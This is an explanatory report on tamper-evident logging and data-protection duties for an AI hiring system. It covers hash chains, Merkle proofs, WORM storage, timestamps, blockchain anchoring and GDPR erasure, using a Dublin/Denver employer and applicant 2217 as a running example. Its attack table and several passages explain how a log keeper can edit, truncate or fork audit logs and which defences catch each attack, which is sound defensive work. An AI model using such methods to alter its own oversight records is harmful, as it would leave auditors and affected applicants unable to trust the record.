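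Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after a break-in, the machine will record whatever the intruder wants, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent one. Preventing deletion takes write-once media or a paper printout. A deletion also goes undetected until the logging machine next communicates with the trusted machine. If the two had a fast, reliable and permanent connection, the logging machine could send every entry to the trusted machine immediately, and the problem would not arise. Most offices now have a connection like that, so an employer should probably consider this option before anything more elaborate.

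Forward security also assumes that whoever runs the log starts out honest. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach contrast this with their own assumption that nobody trusts the log's keeper at any stage. An employer that kept the first key, A(0), could recreate every later key and rewrite the log from the first entry. The scheme therefore helps applicant 2217 only if somebody outside the employer holds A(0), and the applicant would need that person's help to check a tag. In *BAF and FI-BAF* (2012), Yavuz, Ning and Reiter developed forward-secure schemes that anyone can verify, which would suit a court better.

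A log needs a separate defence against having its end cut off. If the log stores its old tags in readable form, an intruder can delete the last week of entries and put back the tag that was correct a week ago, and the shortened log will look complete. Schneier and Kelsey require a special closing entry, which the intruder cannot forge at an earlier point in the log. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that encrypts the tags it stores so that an intruder cannot recover an old one.

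### Merkle trees: proving one entry at a time

A chain is an inefficient way to prove that a particular entry is in the log. To connect an entry to the latest hash, a checker has to work through every entry after it. In a log of a million entries, that means about half a million hashes on average, or 16 MB.

A Merkle tree shortens the work by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until only one hash, the root, remains. For eight entries it looks like this:

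```
                    root
                 /        \
            H1-4            H5-8
           /    \          /    \
        H1-2    H3-4    H5-6    H7-8
        /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
       H1  H2  H3  H4  H5  H6  H7  H8
```

H3 is the hash of entry 3, H3-4 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined together, and so on. Like the last hash in a chain, the root changes if anyone alters, removes or reorders an entry.

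Suppose a rejected applicant has a copy of entry 3 and a root from a source they trust. To prove that the entry is in the log, the employer sends the hashes H4, H1-2 and H5-8. The applicant hashes entry 3 to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H3-4, combines that with H1-2 to get H1-4, and combines that with H5-8. If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the log at that position. The three hashes form an inclusion proof, which the applicant can check without seeing anyone else's entries.

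Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a log of about a million needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach report that, for a log of 80 million events, their prototype returned a 3 KB proof where a hash chain might need 800 MB.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged. Suppose a log has six entries on Monday, when an auditor saves its root, and eight on Tuesday. The employer sends H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8. The auditor combines H1-4 and H5-6 to get Monday's root, then uses all three hashes to get Tuesday's. If both match, nobody has changed the first six entries. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

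The largest test of these methods is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates used to verify websites' identities. Under its specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the software puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. This prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a genuine entry.

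Certificate Transparency logs also issue receipts. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. If the log later fails to produce an inclusion proof, whoever holds the timestamp has evidence against the log's operator. An employer could similarly send each applicant a signed receipt with the decision. The applicant would then have evidence of what the employer recorded, without needing access to the log. Receipts would cover only the events for which the employer chose to issue them.

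### Somebody has to check

These proofs have no effect unless someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach say that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will audit an entry. Their design needs at least one auditor whom the keeper cannot corrupt, and anyone who submits an entry must immediately pass the resulting root to the auditors.

The recipients also have to compare the roots they receive. A dishonest employer could keep two logs, one showing that the recruiter read application 2217 and one showing that nobody opened it, and give the auditor and the applicant different roots. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss this kind of deception, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The usual remedies are for the recipients to exchange roots or for the keeper to publish a single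 root where everyone can see it.

### Storage that blocks changes

Some storage can be set up to block changes to existing records. In Linux, for example, an administrator can mark a file as append-only. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of protection for AI agents, most of which keep a plain log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The append-only mark works well against a rogue program with limited rights, but an administrator can remove it.

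Whether WORM storage can withstand administrators depends on its mode. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the documentation for Amazon's cloud storage, describes two modes:

- In **governance mode**, most users cannot delete or overwrite a locked file, but anyone with a special permission can. Amazon's web console includes the override by default, so an administrator with that permission can delete a locked file as easily as any other.
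- In **compliance mode**, no user can delete the file or shorten the lock, including the root user, who controls the whole account. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the account itself.

An employer that advertises "WORM storage" may be using either mode, so a buyer or auditor should ask which. Compliance mode gives much better evidence that the employer's own staff have not altered or deleted records. But an employer that locks the wrong file for ten years cannot delete it sooner, which is a problem if the file contains personal data.

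The lock applies to one version of a file. Someone can still upload an altered file under the same name, or hide the original behind a marker with a simple delete command. The original remains, but an auditor who opens only the newest version won't see it, so auditors should ask for the full version history.

AWS also offers a legal hold, which blocks deletion indefinitely, but any user with the right permission can lift it. A newer option locks a file until some event occurs and for a fixed period afterwards. The Denver employer could use it to keep the records of a disputed rejection until a year after the claim ends.

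WORM storage cannot protect a record before it arrives, so if the employer copies its log to the archive every night, an administrator can edit that day's entries before they are copied. A hash chain that the software calculates as each event happens, with frequent outside copies of the latest hash, would leave much less time for undetected edits.

### Timestamps and qualified ledgers

A timestamping authority can hold the outside copy. The employer sends it only a hash, not the log itself, and the authority returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. Under the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's law on electronic identification and trust services, a "qualified" timestamp from an approved provider carries a legal presumption that the time is accurate and the data are intact. Digdir, Norway's digitalisation agency, lists further EU rules on the time sources for these timestamps.

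A timestamp proves that the log existed by a given time, but not that it was the only version. An employer could timestamp two versions on 3 March and later produce whichever suited it, but it could not write a third in June and pass it off as the one from March. This is a considerable improvement, because people usually tamper with records only once they know what the dispute is about.

In 2024 the EU added a more ambitious service to eIDAS, the qualified electronic ledger. According to Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers*, one or more qualified trust service providers must create and manage such a ledger. It must establish where each record came from, put the records in a unique chronological order and make any later change immediately detectable. Under Better Regulation's *Article 45k Legal effects of electronic ledgers* (2024), the records are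 then presumed to be intact and in the correct order.

If the Dublin employer used such a ledger, applicant 2217 would have to produce evidence that someone had altered the record. Otherwise, the employer might have to show that nobody had altered it. This seems reasonable if the provider is truly independent. The presumption covers only the record's order and integrity, so the applicant could still argue that the recruiter never read the application. The employer may also rely on an ordinary log, since a court cannot reject an electronic ledger solely because it isn't qualified.

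EU law describes an electronic ledger as a sequence of records and does not require a blockchain. A Commission regulation of December 2025 names the standards for qualified ledgers (Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law). In March, CEN (2026) published a European specification, CEN/TS 18264, on the policies, functions and security that qualified ledger services need.

### What a blockchain adds, and what it costs

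A public blockchain is a ledger maintained by many independent computers, so no single company can easily rewrite it. To anchor a log, the employer publishes only the latest 32-byte root on the blockchain and keeps the entries private. Anyone with an entry and its inclusion proof can check it against the public root.

Bindschaedler and colleagues published 100 roots on a test network to measure the cost. They then estimated prices for 100,000 log entries on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper "layer-2" network that bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum. The estimates assume one entry a second and a price of $2,500 for ether, Ethereum's currency.

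| Entries per published root | Time an attacker has before the next root | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The computing work was measured, but the fees are assumptions, and fees on these networks fluctuate widely. At the same assumed prices, an employer that published one root a day would pay about $2,500 a year on Ethereum or less than a dollar on a layer-2 network. However, publishing only once a day would give an administrator up to a day to rewrite recent entries.

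Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. They consider a hash chain with WORM storage sufficient for internal audits, and suggest that a timestamp or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties already trust the same auditor. Their argument seems right, although their study did not directly compare the alternatives. A blockchain still requires some agreement. The applicant must know which account belongs to the employer, or the employer could maintain two and reveal only the convenient one. The applicant also needs the entry and its proof, which the blockchain does not contain.

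For the Dublin office, a qualified timestamp would probably do most of what a blockchain does and have a clearer status in an EU court. A blockchain is easier to justify when two companies in different countries disagree about what an AI agent did and neither accepts the other's auditor.

### How much these methods slow a system down

The delay from tamper-resistant logging is negligible for an employer that ranks job applications. Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded 10,000 artificial agent events on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory, repeating the test 30 times. A plain log took a median of 20.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event, and the full system, with hash chain, Merkle tree and signed anchors, took 47.6. They describe the system as adding about 48 microseconds, but that is the total time per event. The system adds about 27 microseconds to the time a plain log takes.

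Every hundredth event took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software then had to build a tree and sign the transaction that publishes its root. A live system could do this in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event, so a million events would take about half a gigabyte. The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent. In that test, the full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds.

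In the same study, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering the researchers tried, and every attempt to present a second version of the log, with no false alarms. The researchers ran each attack only once, and the design was meant to catch all of them, so the results mostly confirm that the software works as intended.

The researchers' structured entries may matter as much to an investigator as the hashes. A text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field in the structured log returned only the relevant entry. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because the researchers tested it against a bare text log and wrote the queries themselves.

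Earlier designs were also fast enough for most offices. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 when another machine produced the signatures.

Speed is a serious problem for a log that records everything a busy server does. Nitro logs system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or start a process. There can be many thousands of these per second. An intruder can sometimes take over the machine and alter an entry while it waits in a queue, so Nitro tags each entry inside the core of the operating system as soon as the event occurs.

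Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical processor cores and 300 GB of memory, running each experiment 30 times. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under seven deliberately heavy workloads, and 2 to 10 times better under more realistic ones, such as web browsing and encryption.

Under the heavy workloads, Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2% of its log data, while QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98%. A fast logger with Nitro's cryptography added and no other changes lost about 10% to 52%, so the gains depended on designing the logging and the cryptography together.

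These losses undermine a log as evidence even when nobody has tampered with it. If the system drops an entry before hashing it, the chain looks intact despite the gap. If it drops the entry afterwards, the check fails, and an investigator may suspect tampering when the computer was only overloaded. A hiring system is unlikely to come close to these loads, but a company with thousands of AI agents might, and it should test its logger at full load before relying on it.

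Nitro cannot stop an attacker from wiping the disk, so it still needs a copy of the log elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues offer a lighter version that discards repetitive entries before tagging them. They recommend the full version for financial companies, governments and others that need a more complete record.

### Attacks and defences

In this table, we assume the attacker controls the log and understands how it works. "Outside copies" means a trustworthy outsider regularly receives the latest hash or root through an auditor, a timestamp or a blockchain.

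| Attack | Hash chain alone | Forward-secure keys, with the first key held outside | Outside copies of the latest hash or root | WORM storage in compliance mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | Missed if the attacker recalculates the chain | Detected if the entry predates the break-in | Detected if the entry predates the last copy | Prevented until the lock expires |
| Delete an entry | Missed if the attacker recalculates the chain | Detected if the entry predates the break-in | Detected if the entry predates the last copy | Prevented until the lock expires |
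| Reorder entries | Missed if the attacker recalculates the chain | Detected if the entries predate the break-in | Detected if the entries predate the last copy | Prevented until the lock expires |
| Cut off the end | Missed | Detected if the log requires a closing entry or encrypts its stored tags | Detected if the cut goes back past the last copy | Prevented for entries already in storage |
| Show different logs to different people | Missed | Missed for entries after the break-in | Detected if the recipients compare copies | Missed if the keeper runs two archives |
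| Never record an event | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Record an event falsely | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Software that does not act until it has stored a record can make unrecorded events rarer. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that future work add special hardware to prove to outsiders that the logging software is the unmodified published version.

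## How can a log be permanent when personal data must be erased?

An organisation can delete personal data and still verify its log, but only if it plans for deletion before writing the first entry. The usual design keeps hashes or encrypted entries in the permanent log and stores the readable data or the decryption keys separately, where staff can erase them. EU regulators accept this in principle, but a leftover hash can still count as personal data, and erasing the data destroys most of the log's value as evidence.

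### How long the employer may keep the data

Article 5 of the GDPR lets an organisation keep data that identify people only as long as its purposes require. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data. A hash chain makes any removal look like tampering, and WORM storage in its strict mode blocks removal. If the Dublin employer wrote applicants' names and scores directly into such a log, it could not delete them on time without breaking the log.

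Article 17 allows an organisation to refuse erasure where EU or national law obliges it to keep the data, or where it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. Each exception covers only the necessary data, and only for as long as it is needed.

Once the high-risk duties begin, the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs will be a legal obligation of this kind. An employer that receives an erasure request two months after scoring an applicant could keep the log entries for another four months. But the minimum applies only to logs that the system generates automatically, so it does not justify keeping the CV or the interview notes. Other EU law, particularly data-protection law, can also override the minimum.

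After six months the employer needs another reason to keep the records. A possible discrimination claim is a good reason, since an Irish applicant can have up to twelve months to bring one and the employer may not hear of it immediately. That might justify keeping the relevant records for about fourteen months, but hardly for ten years.

Keeping everything for ever may expose a company to larger fines than deleting too much. Breaching the GDPR's basic principles can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €80 million, compared with €60 million for breaching the AI Act's high-risk duties. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data in an archive that had no way to delete them. The company contested the fine, and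 in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that authorities can fine a company directly if it acted intentionally or negligently.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also says in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that technical impossibility does not justify breaking the GDPR. It adds that an organisation that failed to plan for deletion may have to delete the whole blockchain. The EDPB adopted the final version on 7 July 2026, with very few changes from the 2025 draft, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*.

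The EDPB's guidelines mainly cover ledgers that several parties share, and parts of them do not apply to a chain that one organisation controls. But the EDPB notes that its safeguards could be useful for any blockchain containing personal data, and the same reasoning applies to an employer's hash chain.

### Hashes with a random salt

The simplest change is to store each entry's content in an ordinary database and put only its hash in the chain. The employer can then delete the content without breaking the chain.

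But a plain hash can reveal the data behind it if there are few possible inputs. Suppose an entry consists of a date of birth and a score from 0 to 100. The past century has about 36,500 dates, which makes roughly 3.7 million combinations. A laptop can hash all of them in seconds and find the one that matches.

A salt, which is a long random number, prevents this. For each entry m, the software generates a new salt r and stores this value in the chain:

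c = H(r || m)

A 32-byte salt r has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so nobody without r can test guesses about m. An auditor who has m and r can recalculate c and check it. To erase the entry, the employer deletes m and r. Each entry needs its own salt, because deleting a shared salt would also make the other entries that use it unverifiable.

The EDPB treats a salted hash as personal data while the salt exists. Once the organisation deletes every copy of the salt, including those in backups, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that data protection authorities also expect organisational measures that guarantee the deletion.

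The guidelines give somewhat mixed advice about hashes. In one passage, the EDPB recommends a keyed hash as a proof of existence when an organisation has to put personal data on a blockchain. In another, it advises against putting hashed personal data there at all, because erasure is difficult. The EDPB probably means that a hash is better than readable data, and that avoiding the blockchain is better still. An employer could keep its salted hashes in-house and publish only a daily root that combines thousands of them.

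### Commitments that reveal nothing

The EDPB also suggests cryptographic commitments, some of which hide the content even from someone with unlimited computing power. One well-known type, the Pedersen commitment, stores:

c = gᵐ · hʳ mod p

Here m is the content written as a number, r is random, g, h and p are public, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. With g = 2, h = 3 and p = 23, which are far too small for real use, m = 3 and r = 7 give c = 16, and so do m = 8 and r = 5. Every m from 0 to 10 has exactly one r in the same range that gives 16, so once the employer has deleted m and r, the stored 16 gives no information about m.

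The disadvantage is that the proof is weaker, because anyone who could work out which power of g equals h could later claim that the commitment contained a different score. Nobody can do this today with numbers of realistic size, but a large quantum computer could. Salted hashes may therefore suit a log that will be needed as court evidence in twenty years, even though they don't hide the content quite as completely.

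### Destroying the key

An employer can also encrypt each applicant's entries with a separate key and destroy that key when the data expire. This is useful with WORM storage, where nobody can delete the file before the lock ends. The software calculates the hash chain from the encrypted text, so the chain can still be verified after the key is destroyed.

However, the full encrypted content stays in the log, and anyone who copied the key can read it. The EDPB regards encrypted personal data as personal data, and warns that even excellent encryption will eventually become too weak to protect data that a blockchain keeps indefinitely. A salted hash exposes less, because someone who steals an old salt still has to guess what the entry contained, whereas a stolen key opens all of that applicant's entries.

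Backups can also prevent key destruction. If the employer copies its keys to WORM storage every night, it cannot destroy any of them before the lock ends.

### Logs that expire

Letting whole logs expire may be the most practical option for many employers. Each month, the employer starts a new log that begins with the last hash of the old one, and it deletes each log when its retention period ends. It can keep some records longer than others, for example by keeping scores longer than the times at which recruiters opened applications.

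Expiry alone cannot satisfy a request to delete one person's entries early. It also keeps an entry from 1 March until the entries from 31 March expire, which is slightly longer than necessary. If an applicant sues, the employer can copy that person's entries and their inclusion proofs into a case file and delete the rest of the month's entries on schedule.

### When a leftover hash is still personal data

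Whether a leftover hash is personal data depends partly on who holds it. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. The SRB then passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning Deloitte could not tell who wrote them without additional information. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data.

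The Court ruled that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the recipient cannot identify the people concerned, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, the recipient, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the privacy law for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the Court's reasoning to the GDPR.

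Suppose the Dublin employer sends salted hashes to an outside auditor and keeps the salts. The hashes are personal data for the employer, which should probably name the auditor in its privacy notice. They may be anonymous for an auditor who acts independently. But if the auditor only follows the employer's instructions, the hashes are personal data for both, under the approach in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines are a draft, open for public consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

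The draft asks whether anyone relevant could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The chance need not be zero, but it must be insignificant. A contract that forbids the auditor to identify anyone helps, but does not count as a legal prohibition. On this test, a leftover hash in the employer's log could still be personal data if:

- the vendor or a backup still has the content and the salt;
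- the log shows readable details beside the hash, such as the application number or an exact time that matches an email to the applicant;
- the hash has no salt and the content is easy to guess;
- somebody finds a way to break the hash function.

Even a well-made salted hash may fail one of the draft's three criteria, "No Record Isolation", because it is a value unique to one person. A hash that fails may still count as anonymous, but the employer must analyse whether anyone could single that person out. In its blockchain guidelines, the EDPB accepts that an anonymised entry can remain on a chain so that people can verify the other entries. That supports keeping the hash once the employer has deleted the content, the salt and every link to the applicant.

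### One erasure request, step by step

Suppose the system gives application 2217 a score of 38 on 3 March 2028. The recruiter opens the application for four seconds, and the employer sends a rejection on 10 March. On 2 May the applicant asks the employer to erase everything.

The employer keeps the application and the log's content in an ordinary database. Its permanent log holds only salted hashes, and a private index links application 2217 to its entries there. The employer has decided to keep records of rejections for fourteen months in case of a claim.

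It normally has one month to reply. It can refuse part of the request for now, but must explain why and tell the applicant how to complain to the Irish data protection authority.

| Record | After the request in May 2028 | After 10 May 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Spare copies of the CV and the entry on a list for future vacancies | Deleted | Deleted |
| The application | Kept for a possible claim, with restricted access | Deleted |
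| Score, system version and recruiter's actions | Kept under the AI Act until 3 September, then for a possible claim | Deleted, along with the salts |
| Index connecting application 2217 to the log | Kept | Deleted |
| Salted hashes and daily roots | Kept | Kept |

After May 2029, the chain still passes its checks. The employer can still prove what its log recorded about a neighbouring applicant, because that proof needs only the hash of applicant 2217's entry, not its content. But nobody can use the employer's records to prove that the score was 38 or that the recruiter spent four seconds on the application. The applicant could prove both with a receipt containing the content and the salt, if the employer had issued one.

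The employer should also log the deletion itself, giving the date and the rule it applied but not the applicant's name. Otherwise, an auditor could not distinguish a routine deletion from the destruction of evidence. These entries would also make it easy for the auditor to notice a batch of early deletions in the week after a complaint.

An applicant who is thinking of suing can use Article 18 of the GDPR to require the employer to keep data that the employer no longer needs but the applicant needs for a claim. The applicant would do better to use this right than to ask for erasure.

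Deletion also makes it harder to spot bias that builds up over several years. The employer could keep monthly statistics, such as average scores for men and women, but the EDPB warns that aggregate statistics can reveal information about individuals. For example, if only one woman applied in April, the average for women that month is her score.

### OpenAI and the chats it could not delete

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, and a court can order a company to keep data that it would normally delete. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, the news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it had used their articles. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

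In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked instead whether it could separate out or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted, according to Law360's *OpenAI*. On 13 May she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business use through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

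OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang declined to reconsider, but later that month she told the parties that the order was "not forever" and that the chats would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In June, District Judge Sidney Stein also rejected OpenAI's challenge. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

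The two sides then agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve logs from 26 September. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to web domains the news organisations had identified, wherever the users were.

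Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified logs in November 2025 and another 88 million in March 2026. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the news organisations asked her court in July to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence.

OpenAI reasonably objected that the order covered the private chats of people with no connection to the case. The later use of de-identified logs suggests that the court did not need everyone's identifiable chats. But the parties could only sample logs that still existed, and no later order could have restored deleted ones.

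A company with offices in Dublin and Denver could face the same problem if it stored both offices' records in one log. A US court order about hiring in Denver could also stop it from deleting Irish applicants' data. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member state law, so the US order would not qualify by itself. Separate logs with separate keys would make a narrower order easier to follow, although a US court can sometimes demand data that a company holds abroad.

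### The reviewer's privacy

A log that shows whether a recruiter read an application also records how the recruiter works. In a similar example from the EDPB's draft, a taxi company collects location data to plan routes, but the data also shows when drivers take breaks. The drivers have rights over this data because it relates to them. The recruiter's written reasons for an override are personal data too, because the Court held in *EDPS v SRB* that opinions are necessarily closely linked to the person who holds them.

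The Dublin employer must therefore tell its recruiters what it logs and why, and have a lawful reason for collecting it. Their consent is rarely a sound legal basis, because employees can seldom refuse freely. An employer that collects opening times to check oversight cannot simply reuse them to rank recruiters by speed.

The applicant's right to information can conflict with the recruiter's privacy. In a 2023 case against the Finnish bank Pankki S, a customer who had also worked there wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why they had done so, but could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively and the employees' own rights were taken into account. Applicant 2217 could therefore probably find out when somebody opened the application, but not automatically who.

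The employer could replace recruiters' names in the log with codes and let only a few people outside the recruitment team match codes to names, for an audit or a claim. The codes would still be personal data for the employer, but managers could not casually browse the record of a colleague's working day. Complete anonymity would defeat the log's purpose, because an investigator may need to ask the recruiter what happened.

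In the US, the recruiter's rights depend on the state. California's privacy law has fully covered employees since 2023, so a recruiter there can ask a covered employer for a copy of this data. Colorado's law generally excludes people acting as employees, so it gives the recruiter no equivalent right.

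## How do these duties shape the design of a system?

The rules leave most of the design to the companies that build and use the system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and oversight, but no particular architecture. The employer with offices in Dublin and Denver can therefore use one design for both, with different settings in each. Logging takes very little computing time, and the main expense is paying enough people to read the applications.

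### One application, from intake to audit

Suppose application 2217 arrives in March 2028, after the high-risk duties have begun to apply to the Dublin office. It passes through seven steps.

| Step | Component | Duty it serves | Record it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Application portal | Telling applicants about the system | Time received, fingerprint of the files, version of the notice shown |
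| Model output | Ranking system behind a gateway | Automatic logging (AI Act, Article 12) | System version, score, main factors |
| Review queue | Work list with a daily limit for each recruiter | Giving overseers enough support (Article 26) | Who received the application, and when |
| Human decision | Review screen | Interpreting and overriding the output (Article 14) | First judgment, pages displayed, decision, reason |
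| Notice | Outbox that holds letters for two days | Explaining a rejection | Text sent, reasons given, time of delivery |
| Appeal | Separate queue for a second reviewer | Human review (Colorado) | Request, new evidence, outcome |
| Audit | Checking tool with a read-only copy of the log | Monitoring, and access for regulators | What the auditor checked, and any gaps |

One page of the applicant's CV is a poor scan. The ranking system misses a job listed there, counts four years of relevant experience when the vacancy asks for six, and returns a score of 38. The portal has kept the original file, so someone can later find the mistake by comparing the file with the system's count.

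The review screen shows the recruiter the application before the score. The recruiter reads for about five minutes, also overlooks the blurred job, and enters "unsure". The screen then shows the score of 38, and the recruiter rejects the application. Showing the score last loses much of the time a ranking is meant to save, because the recruiter has to read the application before seeing how it ranks. But it gives the employer an independent first judgment, which makes override rates easier to interpret and, in Denver, would help rebut the presumption of influence.

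The rejection waits in the outbox for two days before it goes out with an explanation. In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law said that citing "internal standards" was not specific enough. If a score was a principal reason for the rejection, the draft required the letter to state the score and the personal data behind it. An employer that could not explain how the system had influenced a decision would not comply. The adopted rules may differ, but a system that saves the main factors when it scores an applicant can meet either version. The law firm Seyfarth adds that, under the proposed rules, applicants should not receive unexplained internal codes, so the letter has to say "four years of relevant experience; six required" instead of "EXP-2".

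That sentence lets the applicant spot the mistake and send a clean copy of the page. A second recruiter reads it, counts six years and moves the application to the interview list. No EU rule clearly entitles a Dublin applicant to this second review if a recruiter really made the first decision. Article 86 of the AI Act does entitle them to an explanation of the system's role. The employer might still offer the review in both offices, because this one revealed a scanning fault that the vendor needs to know about.

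### What one record contains

This is the record of the first recruiter's decision. Only its salted hash goes into the permanent log, so the employer can still erase the record's contents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2028, 15:10:22 |
| Versions | Ranking system 4.1; review policy 7 |
| Input reference | Application 2217, first upload, hash 9ac4 |
| Output | Score 38; four years of experience counted, six required |
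| Reviewer | R-07, who may reject or interview without a manager's approval |
| What the reviewer saw | All three pages of the CV from 15:04:05; score from 15:09:32 |
| Action | First judgment "unsure"; final decision "reject"; changeable until 5 March, 15:10 |
| Reason | "Two years short of the required experience" |
| Previous record | Hash e85d |

The policy version matters because the employer's own rules change too. If policy 7 requires a full reading of every low-scoring application and policy 6 did not, an auditor needs to know which version R-07 was following.

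Several recent proposals contain similar log fields. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool that searches for gaps in companies' compliance with the AI Act, checks for the system's identity, time, input reference, output, operator, risk flags and a link to the system version. It treats these fields as mandatory, which goes further than the Act does for hiring systems. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture, adds the reviewer's authority and the information shown to them.

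Employers can easily overlook the reviewer field. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a software team that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing AI systems, partly to meet Article 12. The team could then trace errors, but the tool identified only the customer organisation, not the individual user. Identifying users would have meant changing how people log in, and might have conflicted with their privacy. If the Dublin log had a similar gap, it would show only that somebody at the company had rejected application 2217.

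### Does the record show that oversight took place?

A log of inputs and outputs would look the same whether R-07 spent six minutes on the application or rejected it immediately. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that such logs are "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work. Its reasoning is that many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible, or from oversight that nobody exercised, more than from a single wrong output. It proposes a minimum record with six elements:

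| Element | What this could mean in Dublin |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The case passes from R-07 to the second reviewer |
| Declared and observed role of the system | The policy calls the score advice, but recruiters follow it 99% of the time |
| Oversight checkpoints | The recruiter must open the application before deciding |
| Repair episodes | Somebody notices the misread CV and corrects it |
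| Grounding signals | The recruiter compares the score's factors with the CV |
| Final decision ownership | R-07 is responsible for the rejection |

The diagnosis is right, but the legal claim seems too strong, because Article 12 largely lets providers choose which events to log. Janssen (2026) argues more carefully in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a basic log may satisfy part of the logging duty and still be useless as evidence of the oversight that Article 14 requires. To establish that a person could have intervened, a record must show that they had the authority and enough time to do so at that moment. The sample record includes both, in the reviewer field and the deadline of 5 March. Janssen also warns that a record with all the right fields may be false, or may accurately describe an incompetent review.

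The evidence for the six elements is thin. The ICML paper illustrates them with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The passenger had a screenshot of the advice, so the outcome did not depend on a missing log. Naming an owner for the chatbot's answers might have spared the airline an argument about responsibility, but the case offers little evidence about the other elements. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three expert panels would judge the same cases from different kinds of record, but the July 2026 report includes no results.

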